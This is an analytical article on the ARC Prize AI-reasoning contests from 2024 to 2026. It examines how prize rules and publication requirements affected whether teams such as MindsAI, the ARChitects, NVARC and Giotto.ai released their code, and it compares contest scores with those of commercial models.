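On these figures, publishing loses money if it lowers the team's chance of eventually winning the Grand Prize by more than about 4 percentage points. Including a $50,000 paper award raises that threshold to 12.5 points. A team that thought it had little chance of reaching 85% would do better to publish. So would a team whose rivals were about to publish something equally good, because its secret would soon be worth little.

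Publishing also earned less credit than the rules implied. MindsAI lost its place on the final leaderboard, but ARC Prize still reported the team's 55.5% score as the new record. Li and colleagues call the ARChitects the second-place team in their paper. MindsAI kept much of the recognition for finishing first, and it could read everyone else's code.

### How the organisers read the result

ARC Prize called the year "a very successful experiment". It knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and described this as the big surprise of 2024. It conceded that the open-source incentive was "not quite compatible with these types of teams", citing MindsAI as evidence.

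The startup explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one team. A company with investors gains little from $25,000, and exclusive technology may be the main thing it has to sell. However, the announcement does not show that MindsAI had investors when it chose to keep its method closed. A small independent team hoping to win the Grand Prize would also have had to weigh $25,000 against keeping its method private.

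Although the best program stayed private, the condition did get the ARChitects to publish one that scored only two points less, along with a full account of how it worked. For anyone starting on the 2025 contest, their code was probably almost as useful as MindsAI's would have been. If the ARChitects had also kept their code private, the best published solution from the contest would have scored only 40%.

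Some researchers published with no prize money at stake. Jeremy Berman, for example, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set through the separate leaderboard and released his code. The organisers still decided that the arrangements needed to change, and promised a 2025 contest that would account for the different incentives of academics, independent researchers, startups and large labs.

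## 2025 and 2026: new rules and what the teams did next

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after the prize announcement, ARC Prize and OpenAI presented results for o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. With 172 times as much computing power it scored 87.5%, above the Grand Prize target. The contest record, set by MindsAI less than six weeks earlier, was 55.5% on the private set.

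The cheaper run cost an estimated $26 per puzzle and the more expensive one about $4,560, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The organisers revised both estimates as OpenAI published prices for similar models. For comparison, they had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training.

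### Recognition without publication

o3 could not have won the 2024 prize even if OpenAI had finished it before the November deadline. Contest programs ran offline on Kaggle's machines, so OpenAI would have had to hand over the model, and the open-source condition would then have required it to publish the code. The Grand Prize also depended on the private evaluation set, which o3 never attempted.

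Systems like this could still appear on the separate leaderboard, which paid no prizes but allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computing per run. The 75.7% run stayed within the spending limit and took first place. ARC Prize released o3's answers and the prompt it had used, but could "only speculate" about how the model worked. OpenAI also got a public presentation with the organisers while keeping its method closed.

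OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi*, it scored 41% or 53% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned, and less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor the organisers had just launched.

The organisers repeated their promise to continue the contest until someone published an efficient solution. They could not reasonably keep using the old puzzles, both because of o3's result and because they had found that a large combination of the 2024 Kaggle entries would score 81% on the private set.

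### Publish first, then see the score

The 2025 contest opened on 26 March with ARC-AGI-2, which has the same grid format but more complex rules. Its semi-private and private sets have 120 puzzles each. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. ARC Prize doubled the computing allowance and raised the Grand Prize to $700,000, but left the five top-score prizes unchanged.

It also changed the order of scoring and publishing:

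| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| During the contest | Teams see their scores on the private set | Teams see their scores on the semi-private set |
| When entries close | A team knows the score that will decide its prize | A team has only an estimate of that score |
| The team's choice | Publish and claim the prize, or keep both the code and the score | Publish, or leave without an official score |
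| After publication | Organisers confirm the winners | Organisers release the private-set scores and name the winners |

If the 2025 rules had applied in 2024, MindsAI would have had a live score but no official result for the organisers to report as a record. It would also have had to publish its method before knowing whether it had won $25,000 or $10,000. The new order of steps stopped teams from tuning their programs to the prize puzzles.

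However, a live score is still a good estimate of a team's true success rate. On 120 puzzles, the score of a team with a true rate of 27% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A team with a large lead can be fairly sure it is the best, show its live score to investors, and leave without publishing its code. The rule may also discourage some teams from publishing, since a team near fifth place gives up its code without knowing whether it will be paid.

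### MindsAI publishes and finishes third

In the 2025 contest, MindsAI competed as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs". This time it released its code and won $5,000 for third place. The table compares the official results with a saved copy of ARC Prize's live standings from before the contest closed.

| Team | Live score on the saved page | Official private score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Not in the top five | 24.03% | $25,000 |
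| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | $10,000 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | $5,000 |
| Lonnie | Not in the top five | 6.67% | $5,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | $5,000 |
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | None listed | None |
| rxe | 10.42% | None listed | None |

Barbadillo's official score was little more than half his live score. Some of the differences between live and official scores may come from changes teams made to their programs after the page was saved, but the differences also show why a team could not treat its live score as final.

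ARC Prize (2025) describes MindsAI's entry as heavily engineered test-time training with voting over augmented puzzles. New parts included tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the program splits text into tokens during training so that the model doesn't depend on any one split. Cole and Osman's paper on the team's earlier work received an honourable mention.

### The winner built on the ARChitects' code

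NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. Puget had won one of the $2,500 paper awards in 2024. According to NVIDIA (2025), they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, half the size of the one the ARChitects had used. According to ARC Prize's technical report on the 2025 contest, their program built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. It cost about $0.20 per puzzle to run.

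NVARC combined this with parts of a second published method, the Tiny Recursive Model, which won Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau the $50,000 first paper prize. Her network has only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate list of numbers that serves as working memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it rereads the puzzle, updates the working memory several times, and then uses that memory to correct the draft. On its own, it scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

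The other two main paper prizes also went to methods that learn from very little outside material. Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer won $20,000 for a program-writing model that retrains on its own attempts, and Isaac Liao and Albert Gu won $5,000 for a network that starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle.

The ARChitects also entered a new system. Unlike their 2024 model, it started with hidden cells, filled them in using the whole two-dimensional grid, and then revised its answer. It finished second, 7.5 points behind NVARC. The ARChitects' 2024 code had helped NVARC beat them, and second place paid $15,000 less than first, but the contest produced a better program than the ARChitects did on their own.

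Others then reused NVARC's work. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that searches for rules without a neural network and solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. It ran through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, leaving almost all the allowed time for NVARC's program. Together, the two programs scored 31.53% on Kaggle's 2026 live leaderboard. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (November 2026) also credits NVARC for releasing its weights and code.

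### The case of Giotto.ai

Giotto.ai, a company in Lausanne, had the highest score on the saved page, 27.08%, but ARC Prize's results post does not mention it. The company may have decided to keep its code closed, as MindsAI had done a year earlier, but there is no direct evidence of this.

One alternative is that its program did much worse on the private set. To miss the top five, its score would have had to fall below 6.53%:

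```
required drop:   27.08 − 6.53 = 20.55 points
standard error of the difference:
                 √(0.27 × 0.73 / 120 + 0.065 × 0.935 / 120) = 0.046, or 4.6 points
```

Bad luck is very unlikely to explain a drop of more than four standard errors, though a technical failure could. The other possibilities are that Giotto.ai withdrew, failed to meet some other condition, or did not publish its code in time. The absence of rxe needs no special explanation, because a drop of four points would have been enough to cause it.

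The company did describe its method. According to AI CERTs, a certification company's news site, Giotto.ai promised in August 2025 to publish a technical report before the end of the year. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026), dated November 2025, appears to be that report. Three of its authors match the head of research, chief technology officer and chief executive listed on *Ignite reason, spark evolution*, a copy of the company's website. Their system encodes puzzles with a vocabulary of 125 tokens and adapts to each puzzle as it runs. In a conference talk, *ARC-AGI a secret sauce for reasoning LLMs?*, Caorsi lists test-time training and a symmetry-based scoring method among the main components, so the system seems to have had much in common with the ARChitects' 2024 entry.

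A technical report would not have been enough to win a prize, because the open-source condition also covers the code. Whatever happened, the company benefited from publicizing its live score, and withholding official scores did not prevent this. The copied website labels the 27.08% "temporary" and places it above xAI's Grok 4 at 16.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 9.9%.

### Larger prizes and earlier publication in 2026

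For 2026 the organisers offered $2 million across three competitions: one for ARC-AGI-2, one for papers, and one for ARC-AGI-3, a new set of small video games. The games come without instructions, so a program has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize kept the requirement that entrants publish before receiving official scores and applied it to all three competitions.

The money for ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) lists three kinds of award:

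- $275,000 for the eight best scores, with $75,000 for first place.
- A $275,000 Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, which judges would score on six criteria. Teams had to attach all their published code within seven days of the deadline.
- A $150,000 bonus for the "first eligible solution" to reach 85% on the private set.

A team could now win the Grand Prize without reaching 85% if its explanation was good enough. For 2026, ARC Prize had originally planned to offer $425,000 for the top score and a $200,000 bonus. Both the original plan and the final rules required teams to publish to be paid, and the final rules added that the organisers would remove prize contenders who refused.

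ARC-AGI-3 also had two milestone prizes for the best open solutions, at the end of June and the end of September, before the contest closed in November. Tufa Labs won the first, which awarded a total of $37,500 to three teams. According to ARC Prize, its program, "The Duck", gave a downloadable language model the state of the game as Python variables. The model wrote code to examine the board, chose a move, saw the result and continued, while the program deleted old messages to save memory. Tufa Labs found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse.

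Under the 2025 rule, rivals could not learn from the leading programs until the contest was over. The milestones addressed this problem. When the contest still had four months to run, the organisers invited entrants to copy the winning programs and improve them.

### The results of 4 December 2026

Four teams scored more than 85% on the private evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, according to Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a technology news report. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The order was reversed on ARC-AGI-3, where Tufa Labs won with 72.56% even though it had published its program partway through the contest. All the winning solutions were open source and could run offline.

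News reports leave some doubt about who received which prize. Paktechstan says that the four teams shared the $150,000 bonus, although the posted rule offered it to the first eligible solution. The same report gives Chen's total winnings as roughly $450,000, including the paper competition, which makes it possible to check part of this:

```
first prize + Grand Prize + whole bonus:       75,000 + 275,000 + 150,000 = $500,000
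first prize + Grand Prize + quarter of bonus:  75,000 + 275,000 +  37,500 = $387,500
```

If Chen won the Grand Prize, he cannot also have received the whole bonus. An equal split of the bonus would fit, with the remaining $62,500 or so coming from his second place on ARC-AGI-3 and from the paper competition. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says that he won the Grand Prize for his score, but under the posted rules it was awarded for the written solution. The separate $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

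### Why the teams became more open

MindsAI refused to share its method in 2024, but Tufa Labs published work in 2025 and 2026. Several things changed in between, and some explain the shift to publishing better than others.

Prize money cannot explain why MindsAI published its method in 2025. The team had given up $25,000 for first place in 2024 by keeping its method closed, then published a year later for $5,000, when the prizes for top scores were the same. By 2026 the prizes were large enough to affect such a decision. A team that reached 85% also had little reason to save its method for a later contest, because the organisers had said that the 2026 contest would be the last official one to use ARC-AGI-2.

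The publication rule probably had some effect, since a team that kept its code closed no longer got an official score. But Cole and Osman described their methods in June 2025, months before the rule required anything from them. The ARChitects and Barbadillo had also published under the old rule.

The new benchmark made secrecy less valuable to MindsAI. Its 2024 program had been the best in the world on ARC-AGI-1, but its new one solved only about an eighth of the ARC-AGI-2 private set. The team was now in third place, behind two rivals that were also publishing, so it had much less to protect than when it was first. By then, anyone could also download the ARChitects' version of test-time training.

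The effect of **the new employer** is harder to judge. A lab that pays salaries may care more about its reputation and hiring than about a prize of a few thousand dollars. Yet the organisers had blamed the 2024 refusal on the incentives of startups, and MindsAI became more open after joining a company. NVIDIA's researchers also published. NVIDIA sells chips and loses little when others copy a puzzle solver, whereas Giotto.ai was promoting its solver as evidence of its technology. A team's openness may therefore depend more on what its company sells than on whether it belongs to a company.

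Closed commercial models had overtaken the contest entries on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024, which reduced the value of any secret about those puzzles. They did so later on ARC-AGI-2, where Giotto.ai's comparison still showed the best contest entry more than ten points ahead of Grok 4. By 5 December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for an open-source system that the startup Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These systems cost about $2 and $30 per puzzle respectively, far more than the $0.20 for NVARC's contest entry.

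The same pressure continued in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard test with 81.2%, almost nine points above Tufa Labs' winning entry. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard test and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. A small team that kept its ARC-AGI-3 program secret would have had the best system that runs offline on Kaggle's machines, but not the best in the world.
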